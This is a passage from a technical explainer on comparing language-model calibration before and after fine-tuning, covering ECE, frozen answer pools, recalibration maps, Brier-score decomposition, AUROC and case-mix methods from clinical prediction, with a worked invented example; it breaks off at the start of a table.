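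The main drawback is that the checkpoints judge answers instead of giving their own. A checkpoint can be calibrated on its own answers but not on the pool. Suppose 70% of the answers in a pool are right, and the two checkpoints from the first example still give confidences of 0.6 and 0.8. Each then has an ECE of 0.10. This is a real error on the pool, but it doesn't show how far a user can trust the confidence that each checkpoint gives its own answers. To measure that, a researcher also has to test the checkpoint's own answers.

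A frozen pool also doesn't remove every effect of accuracy, because it equalizes the share of right answers but not how well the checkpoints distinguish them from wrong ones. Suppose the pool contains one right and one wrong answer to each question, and two checkpoints always give one answer a confidence of 1 and the other 0. If one checkpoint gives the right answer a confidence of 1 on 60% of the questions and the other does so on 80%, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.20, even though both were scored on the same answers.

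Models may also rate their own answers more highly than others. If a pool contains answers from both checkpoints, each checkpoint rates some of its own, and a stronger bias toward them can raise one checkpoint's ECE. Yang and colleagues regard revealing this bias as one of the pool's uses. When it interferes with the comparison, the researcher can use answers from a third model or report results separately for each source.

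The choice of control can change the ranking. The shared pool was the only control to reverse it in 20.8% of the 120 combinations, while reweighting and shared outcomes both reversed it, and the pool did not, in 20.0%. With agreement among samples, the pool was the only control to reverse the ranking in 35% of cases. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the pool as secondary when its result differs from the other two. The calibrated checkpoints suggest a different approach, because the pool is the only control that can't produce a false error from perfectly calibrated ratings. It is the better control for comparing how checkpoints judge answers, but it can't replace a test of the answers they generate.

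### Comparisons that keep every answer

Other proposals change the metric or the choice of models instead of selecting answers. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison by ECE. They took an image classifier with 85.14% accuracy and replaced every confidence with the classifier's accuracy on separate images. Test accuracy stayed the same, while ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling. But the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, because the new confidence no longer distinguished one image from another.

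Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score alongside the calibration error that matches it, which for the Brier score is the squared form. They also propose adding a band and a second curve to the usual plot of accuracy against confidence. The band, drawn around the original curve, shows how much of the score at each confidence level is not due to miscalibration. The second curve shows how often the model gives each confidence level.

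They warn against computing the proper score from the top answer alone, as Tian and colleagues did. With 1,000 options, a model that is always wrong but gives its choice a confidence just above 0.001 has a top-answer Brier score close to 0, even though its Brier score over all the options is close to 1. For free-text answers, a researcher usually can't compute the full score because it requires the model's confidence in every possible answer.

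This approach gives the right result for the 0.6 and 0.8 checkpoints. Both have a calibration error of 0, and their Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.16 differ only because outcomes are more predictable for one than the other. However, it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy on miscalibrated models. If confidence stays at 0.85, for example, higher accuracy alone can lower both ECE and the Brier score.

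Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, point out that ECE also depends on how often a model uses each confidence level. In their example, a model gives an event a probability of 0.3 in some cases and 0.6 in others, but the event happens half the time in both groups, so the errors are 0.2 and 0.1. ECE is 0.19 if 90% of the cases are at 0.3 and 0.11 if only 10% are, even though the error at each level is the same.

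Their alternative compares the predicted and actual probabilities at each confidence level without weighting them by how common that level is. In this example, it adds the squared errors at the two levels, so the mix of cases doesn't affect the result. With continuous probabilities, it shares information between nearby confidence levels using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two predictions are. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested it by ranking four image classifiers on samples of 500 test images. The ranking matched the one from the full set of 10,000 images in 700 of 1,000 trials.

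The method could help if fine-tuning moves answers from one confidence level to another without changing how often the model is right at each level. It doesn't equalize accuracy, though. If two checkpoints always give a confidence of 0.85, the one whose accuracy is closer to 0.85 still has the smaller error. Because the method ignores how often the model gives each confidence, it can also put too much weight on errors at rare confidences, which affect few users.

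A simpler option is to compare models that already have similar accuracy. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an example from *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a large study of image models. The study plots ECE against classification error, so readers can compare each model with others that make about as many mistakes. The textbook quotes the study as calling CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy" by this standard. The ECE in such a plot includes every answer, so two perfectly calibrated models would both have a true ECE of 0.

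The standard depends on which models are in the plot. In the 2021 study, more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated, and size and amount of pretraining didn't fully explain the differences between model families. A checkpoint could therefore look well or poorly calibrated for its accuracy simply because of its model family.

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids most of that problem. A researcher who saves many checkpoints may find two with nearly the same accuracy and can then compare their ECEs directly. It is best to choose the pair using separate questions, since checkpoints chosen for their accuracy on the test itself may match there by chance. Chat tuning sometimes leaves accuracy nearly unchanged, as it did with Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B on MMLU, so the models before and after tuning already form such a pair. When fine-tuning raises accuracy a lot,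 as task fine-tuning often does, there may be no matching pair.

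## Separating a shift in scale from a loss of information

Chat tuning can make a model more confident in every answer without changing the order of its confidences. A developer can undo this with a simple formula. But if the tuned model is now often more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, no rescaling that keeps the order can fix this. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by recalibrating both checkpoints and comparing the remaining error.

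### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration replaces each confidence c with a new value c′ according to a fixed map. The ideal map, which Kängsepp and colleagues call the true calibration map, turns each confidence into the model's accuracy at that confidence. Researchers estimate it from answers already graded as right or wrong, usually by minimizing log loss or the Brier score. These answers must be separate from the test answers, because otherwise the map also fits random variation in the test answers and ECE comes out too low.

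Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. For a single confidence, it divides the log-odds:

logit(c′) = logit(c) / T, where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)).

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5 but never past it. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, has an intercept α and a slope β:

logit(c′) = α + β × logit(c).

A negative intercept lowers every confidence, and a slope below 1 pulls extreme confidences closer together. Temperature scaling is the special case with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T.

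Isotonic regression can fit any map from stated to corrected confidence that never decreases. If answers at a higher confidence level are less accurate than those at a lower one, it merges the two levels and assigns both their combined accuracy. On the ten answers from the start, it changes 0.9 to 0.75 and both 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5, the same correction that brought ECE to 0.

Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and half a confidence of 0.7, and is right on 80% and 40% of them. Its ECE is 0.20. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 2.3, which changes the confidences to 0.73 and 0.59 and still leaves an ECE of 0.13. The second group needs a confidence of 0.4, which no temperature can reach from 0.7. Logistic recalibration with an intercept of −1.53 and a slope of 1.33 gives exactly 0.8 and 0.4. A failed temperature repair is therefore no proof that a model has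 lost information. (With only two confidence levels and rising accuracy, two parameters can always repair the scale.)

More flexible maps can fit more kinds of error, but they need more data. Kumar and colleagues compare maps with a few parameters to histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The number of answers histogram binning needs to reach a given calibration error grows in proportion to the number of bins. They propose fitting a simple map and then averaging its output within each bin. The result takes only a limited number of values, so a researcher can measure its remaining error. With a continuous map, ordinary binning can understate that error.

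### Reading the fitted parameters

If a single temperature brings the tuned model's ECE on new answers back to the base model's level, and AUROC is the same as before tuning, the simplest explanation is that tuning changed the scale of the confidence scores and not the information in them.

A change in accuracy can also move the intercept. Suppose accuracy rises while the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers stay the same. The odds of being right then grow by the same factor at every confidence level, so the intercept changes but the slope doesn't. In the earlier example with confidences of 0.95 and 0.75, raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 doubled the odds at both levels, from 4.5 to 9 and from 0.5 to 1. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the intercept. A researcher who sees a shift of about that size and no change in slope need not assume that tuning changed how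 the model assigns confidence.

AUROC can stay the same even if tuning changes how confidence ranks the answers. For example, tuning could make confidence a better guide to correctness in medicine and a worse one in law, leaving the overall AUROC unchanged. If the two checkpoints gave mostly the same answers, the researcher can check for reordering by computing the rank correlation between their confidences.

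Temperature scaling can also change AUROC slightly on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the top two options on one question probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and on another question gives the top option 0.67 and the other three 0.11 each. It is more confident on the second question. At a temperature of 2, its top confidences become 0.51 and 0.45, so it is more confident on the first. The order of the questions by confidence can't change if each has only two options, or if the researcher rescales the confidence in the chosen answer directly.

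### The temperature repair of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of repair on models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration curves on three evaluations. With two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71.

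Using the same temperature on all three evaluations makes the result more convincing, because fitting a separate temperature to each could have hidden differences between them. Kadavath and colleagues also cite earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both results fit the idea that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. But Kadavath and colleagues describe their temperature test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix. The repaired curves also don't show that discrimination was unchanged.

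In some models, RLHF seems to have done more than change the scale. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC of Llama-70B's probabilities. Their AUC depends on how the answers rank by confidence, so a temperature that preserves the ranking couldn't restore the AUC.

The amount of sharpening can also vary within one model. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, therefore predict a separate temperature for each token and report that this improved calibration by roughly 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. But separate temperatures can reorder the answers, so this improvement doesn't show that a model's original confidences differed from calibrated ones only in scale.

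### Temperatures for newer models

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are still common baselines. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) fits both for models from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama and Gemma 3 families.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) varies the temperature for two models that judge whether one variable directly causes another, with confidence computed from the scores for "yes" and "no". On several of the test networks, a higher temperature lowered the ECE of Gemma-31B, while that of Qwen2.5-72B stayed low and stable. AUROC hardly changed for either model. This is expected because, with two options, temperature doesn't change the order of the confidence scores, so the stable AUROC isn't evidence about what tuning did to the models. The drop in Gemma's ECE shows that at least part of its calibration error was overconfidence that one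 parameter could reduce.

A fitted temperature applies only to confidences computed the same way. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), a study of biomedical classification, the best temperature for one instruction-trained setting was 4.64 when the confidence came from the summed log-probabilities of a label's tokens. Averaging the log-probabilities instead reversed the calibration ranking. If all labels have the same number of tokens, averaging is a form of temperature scaling, since it divides every score by that number. A researcher who switched between summing and averaging from one checkpoint to the next could mistake the resulting change in calibration for an effect of tuning.

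Changing the sampling temperature can't correct some errors. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 as a low-compute alternative to fine-tuning. Even choosing the best one for each prompt afterwards didn't match the fine-tuned models, because temperature can flatten or sharpen a model's probabilities but can't make an option more likely than one the model already ranks above it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still used confident phrases more often than hedged ones in their answers, even at the maximum temperature.

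### Low ECE from a confidence without information

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) shows that a low ECE can mean little after recalibration. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In the paper's test, the other model has learned to keep one of 20 words secret, and the oracle has to name the word from the activations. The oracles are built on Qwen and Gemma chat models. Each is tested on 6,000 cases, and they name the right word in free text 22% to 43% of the time.

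The recalibration maps were fitted to a random half of the cases, and ECE was measured on the other half. The table shows five measures of confidence for the oracle based on Qwen3-8B.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, logistic | ECE, isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of the 20 candidate words | 0.940 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.840 | 0.258 | 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
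| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.423 | 0.107 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Written percentage | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.241 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

After logistic or isotonic recalibration, the written percentage has the lowest ECE in the table, although its AUROC is almost at chance. The oracle wrote a number close to 100% nearly every time, so the map replaced that number with the oracle's overall accuracy. Across all four oracles, isotonic regression brought every one of the ten confidence scores in the recalibration test below an ECE of 0.03. AUROC still separated the useful scores from the useless ones. (The first row concerns different answers from the others, because choosing from the list raised accuracy from 41% to 65%.)

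Temperature scaling did much worse on the written percentages. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" in essentially every case and was right about a fifth of the time. Temperature scaling can lower that confidence no further than 0.5, which would leave an ECE of almost 0.3. The reported ECE is higher, at 0.455, which implies a confidence of about 0.67 and suggests that the fitting procedure capped the temperature.

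The sign of a logistic map's slope needs checking too. For Qwen3.6-27B, written percentages had an AUROC of 0.404, so the oracle tended to write higher numbers for its wrong answers. A logistic map can correct this with a negative slope, which reverses the order. The direction of the relationship then comes from the labels, so the new confidences don't show that the original numbers made sense as confidence.

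Torrielli and colleagues also fitted the maps on ten secret words and tested them on the other ten. For the written percentages on Qwen3-8B, ECE after logistic recalibration was 0.219, compared with 0.009 on the random split. The reported errors imply that the oracle was right about 52% of the time on the words used for fitting and 30% on the rest, so the recalibrated confidence was about 22 points too high on the test words. On Qwen3.6-27B, the two sets of words were about equally hard, and ECE after logistic recalibration stayed below 0.06 for every score. A map that works on held-out questions from the same test may therefore fail on a harder test, even for the same model.

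### Splitting the Brier score

A standard formula separates the three things that the Brier score mixes: calibration, discrimination and how predictable the outcomes are.

Suppose all answers in group k have the same confidence cₖ, and their accuracy is aₖ. The outcomes in the group are ones and zeros with mean aₖ and variance aₖ(1 − aₖ). The average squared difference between the confidence and the outcomes is the squared distance from the mean plus the variance:

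(cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ).

Let wₖ be the group's share of all answers and a the overall accuracy. The variance of all the outcomes together is a(1 − a). It equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their accuracies, so

Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ) = a(1 − a) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)².

Averaging the first expression over the groups and substituting the second gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

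The first term, the reliability error, is the squared calibration error. The second, resolution, is larger when accuracy differs more between confidence levels. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when that accuracy is 50%. Kumar and colleagues combine the last two into one "sharpness" term. The formula is exact when each confidence value has its own bin. If a bin contains different confidences, their variation within the bin adds further terms.

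The two equal groups from earlier have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. Suppose fine-tuning raises their accuracies from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.7 without changing their confidences. The middle row shows the effect of recalibrating the original model instead.

| | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
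| Before tuning, recalibrated to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| After tuning | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Recalibration changes only the reliability error. Fine-tuning changes all three terms of the Brier score, even though the model assigns confidence exactly as before. Reliability error falls by 0.05 and uncertainty by 0.08, while a 0.03 drop in resolution raises the score, so the Brier score falls by 0.10 overall.

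Resolution falls because accuracy rose by 30 points on the less confident answers but only 10 on the more confident ones. The two groups are now closer in accuracy, so knowing an answer's confidence helps less in predicting whether it is right. A researcher would not be justified in concluding from reliability error alone that tuning taught the model to judge its answers, or from resolution alone that tuning made it worse at judging them.

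Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, which is small when accuracy is high. At an accuracy of 0.95, uncertainty is 0.0475, so even confidence that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones can't have a higher resolution than that. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives a ratio with a maximum of 1 at any accuracy. In the example, this ratio still falls from 17% to 6%, because the corrected errors were concentrated among the less confident answers.

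### Which errors tuning fixes

AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of right to wrong answers as long as the distribution of confidence within each group stays the same. But fine-tuning rarely fixes a random sample of errors. It may mainly fix errors on questions that the model could almost answer and where its confidence was already low.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6, and tuning fixes ten errors. In one case, the errors had a confidence of 0.6, and the corrected answers now get 0.9. In the other, the errors already had a confidence of 0.9. All other confidences stay the same. (The numbers are invented.)

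| | Right answers at 0.9 / 0.6 | Wrong answers at 0.9 / 0.6 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 50 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 0.79 |
| Tuning fixes ten errors at 0.6 | 60 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 0.76 |
| Tuning fixes ten errors at 0.9 | 60 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 0.93 |

Accuracy is 70% in both cases, and the right answers have the same confidences. AUROC differs only because different errors remain. If tuning fixed 25 of the 30 errors made at 0.6 confidence, the model would be much more accurate and would have raised its confidence on exactly the answers it corrected. AUROC would still fall to 0.61, because most of the remaining errors would be made with high confidence.

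The mix of errors can greatly affect AUROC, as results from Torrielli and colleagues show. They computed AUROC separately for different types of wrong answer, comparing each with all the right answers. For the oracle based on Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC of the answer's probability was 0.666 overall but 0.908 for one type that made up 20% of the errors. The overall figure is the average across types, weighted by their share of errors, so the other 80% must have had an AUROC of about 0.61. Removing only the easily spotted type would therefore lower AUROC from 0.67 to 0.61 without changing the confidence of any remaining answer.

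### Case mix in clinical prediction

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a risk model at a new hospital. They measure discrimination with the c-statistic, or concordance, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the same as AUROC. It depends partly on the case mix, how much patients differ in their characteristics. Separating survivors from non-survivors is easier among patients aged 20 to 90 than among patients who are all about 70. A lower c-statistic at the new hospital can therefore come from a more uniform group of patients, even if the model's risks are correct. In *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues developed a measure that quantifies the effect of case mix.

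*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic, which is the value to expect if every predicted risk were correct. The researcher uses the model's predicted risk for each new patient to simulate an outcome, computes the c-statistic from the simulated outcomes, and repeats this at least 100 times. The difference between the model-based c-statistic and the c-statistic in the original patients reflects case mix, while its difference from the observed c-statistic in the new patients reflects errors in the model. The researcher can get a second benchmark by refitting the model's coefficients to the new patients and computing the c-statistic again.

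Nieboer and colleagues tested the benchmarks in simulations. When the new patients varied less but the model was still correct, the c-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The model-based value was also about 0.88, so case mix explained the fall. In another scenario, the new patients varied more but the predictor's true effect was weaker. The c-statistic was 0.92 in both groups, but the model-based value was 0.96, which showed that the greater variation had offset the weaker effect.

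Both patterns appeared in real data on brain injuries. A model that predicted death within six months had a c-statistic of 0.71 in the trial used to build it. In one later study, the c-statistic was 0.68 and the model-based value was 0.69, so the decline came mainly from a more uniform case mix. In another, the c-statistic was 0.69, but the model-based and refitted values were both 0.74, which points to wrong coefficients.

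The simulation needs only a list of confidences, so it also works for language models. For the two groups at 0.9 and 0.7 before tuning, it gives an AUROC of 0.66, while the observed AUROC is 0.71. The model separates right from wrong answers better than its confidences imply because they are too close together, which is also why the logistic map needed a slope above 1.

*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability* describes a version of model-based concordance that first recalibrates the predictions to the new data. In the example, this gives 0.71, the same as the observed AUROC. With a single confidence and a correct, increasing recalibration map, the two always agree on a large test, so the calibrated version can't explain why AUROC changed between checkpoints. It is useful for small samples, such as one subject of a larger test.

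The refitted benchmark is even less useful for a single confidence score, because refitting a positive slope and an intercept doesn't change the order of the answers. Nieboer and colleagues' simulated model, which had one predictor, shows the same limit. Refitting can help when a researcher predicts correctness from several signals, such as token probability, stated confidence and agreement, because fine-tuning may change how much weight each should get.

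Clinical researchers also compare the spread of predicted log-odds between groups of patients. They apply the same formula to both groups, so a wider spread means the patients in that group are more varied. But chat tuning changes the formula. If it doubles every log-odds, it doubles the spread even though the questions are no more varied. To compare spreads between checkpoints, a researcher would need to recalibrate both first.

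The biggest difference is that fine-tuning changes which of a model's answers are right, even when the questions are the same, whereas a risk model in a validation study doesn't determine which patients survive. The case-mix methods therefore can't fully separate an improvement in the answers from a decline in the model's ability to judge them. A frozen answer pool is a closer parallel to the clinical setting. Every checkpoint rates the same answers, so the case mix is identical and a change in AUROC must come from the ratings.

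De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, offer a method that could help compare scores across different sets of questions. It adjusts for differences between samples by estimating how likely a patient with given characteristics is to belong to each. For a language model, the characteristics could be a question's subject, format and difficulty for a third model, all of which are fixed before the checkpoint answers. Weighting by them can make scores from different tests more comparable, without the distortion that comes from weighting by whether the checkpoint was right.

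## Running the comparison before and after fine-tuning

An invented example shows how the checks for accuracy, noise and loss of information fit together. A developer fine-tunes a chat model on medical multiple-choice questions, and the ECE of its stated confidence falls from 0.22 to 0.05. The developer concludes that the model has learned to judge its own answers.

### State the claim and fix the test

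The developer could be claiming that users can now take the model's stated confidence closer to face value, which requires a lower ECE on the model's own answers. Or the claim could be that the stated confidence now better separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which requires better discrimination. Writing down the claim, the measure of confidence, the metric and the bins before running anything helps the developer avoid picking whichever metric improved.

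Both checkpoints then answer the same questions, and neither should have trained on those questions or close copies. The researcher grades both sets of answers with the same answer key, or gives them to one grader who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote each answer. The prompt, temperature and length limit also stay the same. A base model and its chat version may need different prompts, in which case the researcher can run the chat version on both, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, to see how much of the change comes from the prompt template.

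### Record every measure and every failure

For each question and checkpoint, the developer saves the answer, the probabilities of the four letters before and after rescaling, the stated confidence, and twenty samples at temperature 1. The claim is about stated confidence, but the other measures can show whether the answers themselves became more concentrated.

Replies without a usable confidence number stay in the record. Suppose the test has 1,040 questions, and the old checkpoint gives no number on 40 of them while the new one always gives one. The old checkpoint is right on 24 of those 40, or 60%, which is also its accuracy on the rest. Leaving them out makes little difference, so the developer compares the checkpoints on the other 1,000 questions. If the old checkpoint had been right on only 10 of the 40, the developer would need to report accuracy with and without them.

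### Report accuracy, mean confidence and signed gap before ECE

Both checkpoints state a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.7.

| Confidence | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 420 of 600 | 420 of 500 |
| 0.7 | 180 of 400 | 330 of 500 |

Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and mean confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.80. The signed gap therefore shrinks from +0.22 to +0.05. Higher accuracy accounts for 15 of those 17 points and lower confidence for 2. The model is overconfident at both confidence levels before and after fine-tuning, so ECE equals the signed gap and splits the same way.

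### Simulate the noise floor

Next, the developer simulates the ECE that each checkpoint would show if it were perfectly calibrated. The simulated ECE averages about 0.013 for both checkpoints and exceeds 0.03 in fewer than 5% of simulations. The new checkpoint's ECE of 0.05 is above that range, so the model is still measurably overconfident. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the simulated average would be about 0.04, and an ECE of 0.05 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

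### Have both checkpoints rate a frozen pool

Before tuning, the developer collected a third model's answers to the same 1,000 questions, and 550 of those answers are right. Both checkpoints now state their confidence in each answer, which appears in the same place in the prompt.

| | Own answers, before | Own answers, after | Pool, before | Pool, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
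| Mean confidence | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

On the pool, ECE falls by only 2 points. This matches the small drop in confidence on the model's own answers, so the new checkpoint seems slightly less confident in general. The other 15 points don't appear, because the answers in the pool didn't improve.

AUROC on the pool stays the same, which is a little surprising, since a model with more medical knowledge should be better at spotting another model's mistakes. The model apparently doesn't use the new knowledge when it states its confidence.

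### Recalibrate each checkpoint

The developer fits a separate logistic map for each checkpoint on another 1,000 graded questions. The old checkpoint's map turns confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 into about 0.70 and 0.45, and the new one's turns them into about 0.84 and 0.66. ECE on the test questions is then about 0.02 for both checkpoints, so a simple map can correct the calibration error in both.

The slopes before and after fine-tuning are similar, at 0.78 and 0.74, but the intercept rises from −0.86 to 0.04. The odds of a right answer double from 1.5 to 3, which alone would raise the intercept by 0.69.

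After recalibration, the new checkpoint still has a better Brier score, 0.179 against 0.225, because it is more accurate, not because its judgement improved. Higher accuracy makes outcomes more predictable, which lowers the score by 0.053. Resolution fell from 0.015 to 0.008, which raises the score by 0.007.

### Resample the questions in pairs

To get an interval for the change in ECE, the developer draws 1,000 questions at random with replacement and includes both checkpoints' results for each question drawn. The developer then computes each checkpoint's ECE and subtracts one from the other. After repeating the draw and the calculation 2,000 times, the developer takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

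Pairing helps because the checkpoints tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and a hard sample then lowers both accuracies. For accuracy alone, there is a formula for this. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, use it to compare models before and after fine-tuning. If tuning fixes c errors and introduces b new ones on n questions, accuracy rises by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of

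√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

Suppose the developer's tuning fixed 200 errors and introduced 50. The standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.015, compared with 0.021 if the two checkpoints had answered unrelated sets of questions. ECE has no such formula in general, so the developer resamples. The 0.17 fall in ECE has an interval of about 0.14 to 0.20, whereas resampling each checkpoint separately would give 0.13 to 0.21.

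The interval is much narrower on the pool. Each answer has the same verdict for both checkpoints, so as long as both are overconfident at every level, the difference in ECE equals the difference in mean confidence. If 150 ratings fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and 50 rose from 0.7 to 0.9, mean confidence fell by 0.020, with an interval of about 0.015 to 0.025, so the small drop is real.

Questions that share a passage, or are translations of the same original, should be resampled as a group. Resampling can't show what would happen if the developer repeated the tuning with another random seed, so finding that out takes more training runs.

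### Read the pattern

The table lists the main patterns. "Pool" means the frozen pool, and AUROC is computed on the model's own answers unless the table names the pool.

| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE falls, accuracy rises, and mean confidence and pool ratings barely change | The answers improved, and the old confidences fit them better | The model may judge its own answers differently from those in the pool |
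| ECE falls, accuracy stays the same, and confidence falls on own answers and on the pool | Tuning lowered the scale of confidence | A change in prompt or parser could also lower the numbers |
| ECE and mean confidence rise, AUROC stays the same, and recalibration removes the error | Tuning raised the scale, and a simple map can undo it | Confidence may separate answers better in one subject and worse in another |
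| AUROC falls on own answers but not on the pool | Tuning mainly fixed errors that were easy to spot | The model may have become worse at judging its own answers in particular |
| AUROC falls on the pool | Confidence says less about whether these answers are right | The model may use fewer distinct numbers, which creates ties |
| AUROC rises on own answers and on the pool | Confidence separates right from wrong answers better | The model may know more about the subject, not about its own limits |
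| Only one measure of confidence changes | Tuning changed the behaviour behind that measure | Wording, answer format or sampling settings may have changed |
| The paired interval for ECE includes zero | The test detects no change | The change may be too small to detect, or may cancel across subjects |

The developer's result fits the first row, except that confidence fell by two points. Users can take the stated confidence more literally, but there is no evidence that the model judges its answers better.

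Few published studies report everything this procedure needs, but accuracy and ECE alone often narrow down the explanations.

### Fine-tuning on what a model already knows

Accuracy and confidence can diverge during a single training run. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tracked both while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They first labeled each training question "known" if the model could already answer it, judging by repeated attempts, and "unknown" if it couldn't.

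They then built six training sets of equal size, raising the share of known questions from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Calibration got worse as that share rose, on the OpenBookQA test and on two other question sets. Replacing one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise ECE. Accuracy showed no such regular trend, so it can't explain the steady rise in ECE.

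The training curves give stronger evidence. When the model trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. The test questions and scoring method stayed the same, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew because confidence rose. When the model trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models, on medical questions requiring free-text answers, and when they updated all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on.

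One proposed explanation is that known questions already match the model's predictions, so training on them quickly makes it overconfident. Selecting the questions this way may add to the effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on 100 questions and is right on 70. A training set of known questions contains only those 70, where the top answer is always right, so log loss is lowest at a confidence of 1. The model learns to assign a probability near 1 on questions like these, but it is still right on only 70% of new ones. Selecting questions by outcome can therefore distort training much as it distorts a calibration test. Ordinary training data mixes known and unknown questions. With a random mix from OpenBookQA, ECE stayed between the curves for all-known and all-unknown data throughout training.

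The two kinds of data also affected discrimination. On questions from outside the training domain, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% whether it was right or wrong. At step 600, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. The average confidences at that step varied by less than 2 points across three training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in training. But the two models make different mistakes, and one model's mistakes may be easier to spot. Having both models rate the same pool of answers would test this.

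Removing known questions doesn't reliably improve calibration. Dropping a quarter of them lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, a science test, but raised it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead keep the known questions and add a penalty for overconfidence on them during training. In one version, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.025, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. The 0.8-point gain in accuracy is too small to explain the 8.7-point fall in ECE.

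Researchers have seen confidence rise during fine-tuning before. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing. Its average confidence rose on new question pairs, on pairs of tweets, and on encyclopedia text, where it reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. The task doesn't apply to encyclopedia text, so no answer is right or wrong and better accuracy can't explain the rise there.

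The same paper reports good calibration before fine-tuning, with an ECE of 0.039 on encyclopedia text. But that figure comes from filling in missing words, a different task from comparing questions, so it can't serve as the "before" value for the fine-tuned model.

### Higher confidence with almost the same accuracy

Instruction training can raise a model's confidence even in languages missing from the training data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three base models on three sets of example responses and report their main results for two of the sets, OpenHermes and Tulu 3. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages with about 14,000 questions in each. Each cell gives the base model first, then the OpenHermes version, then the Tulu 3 version.

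| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
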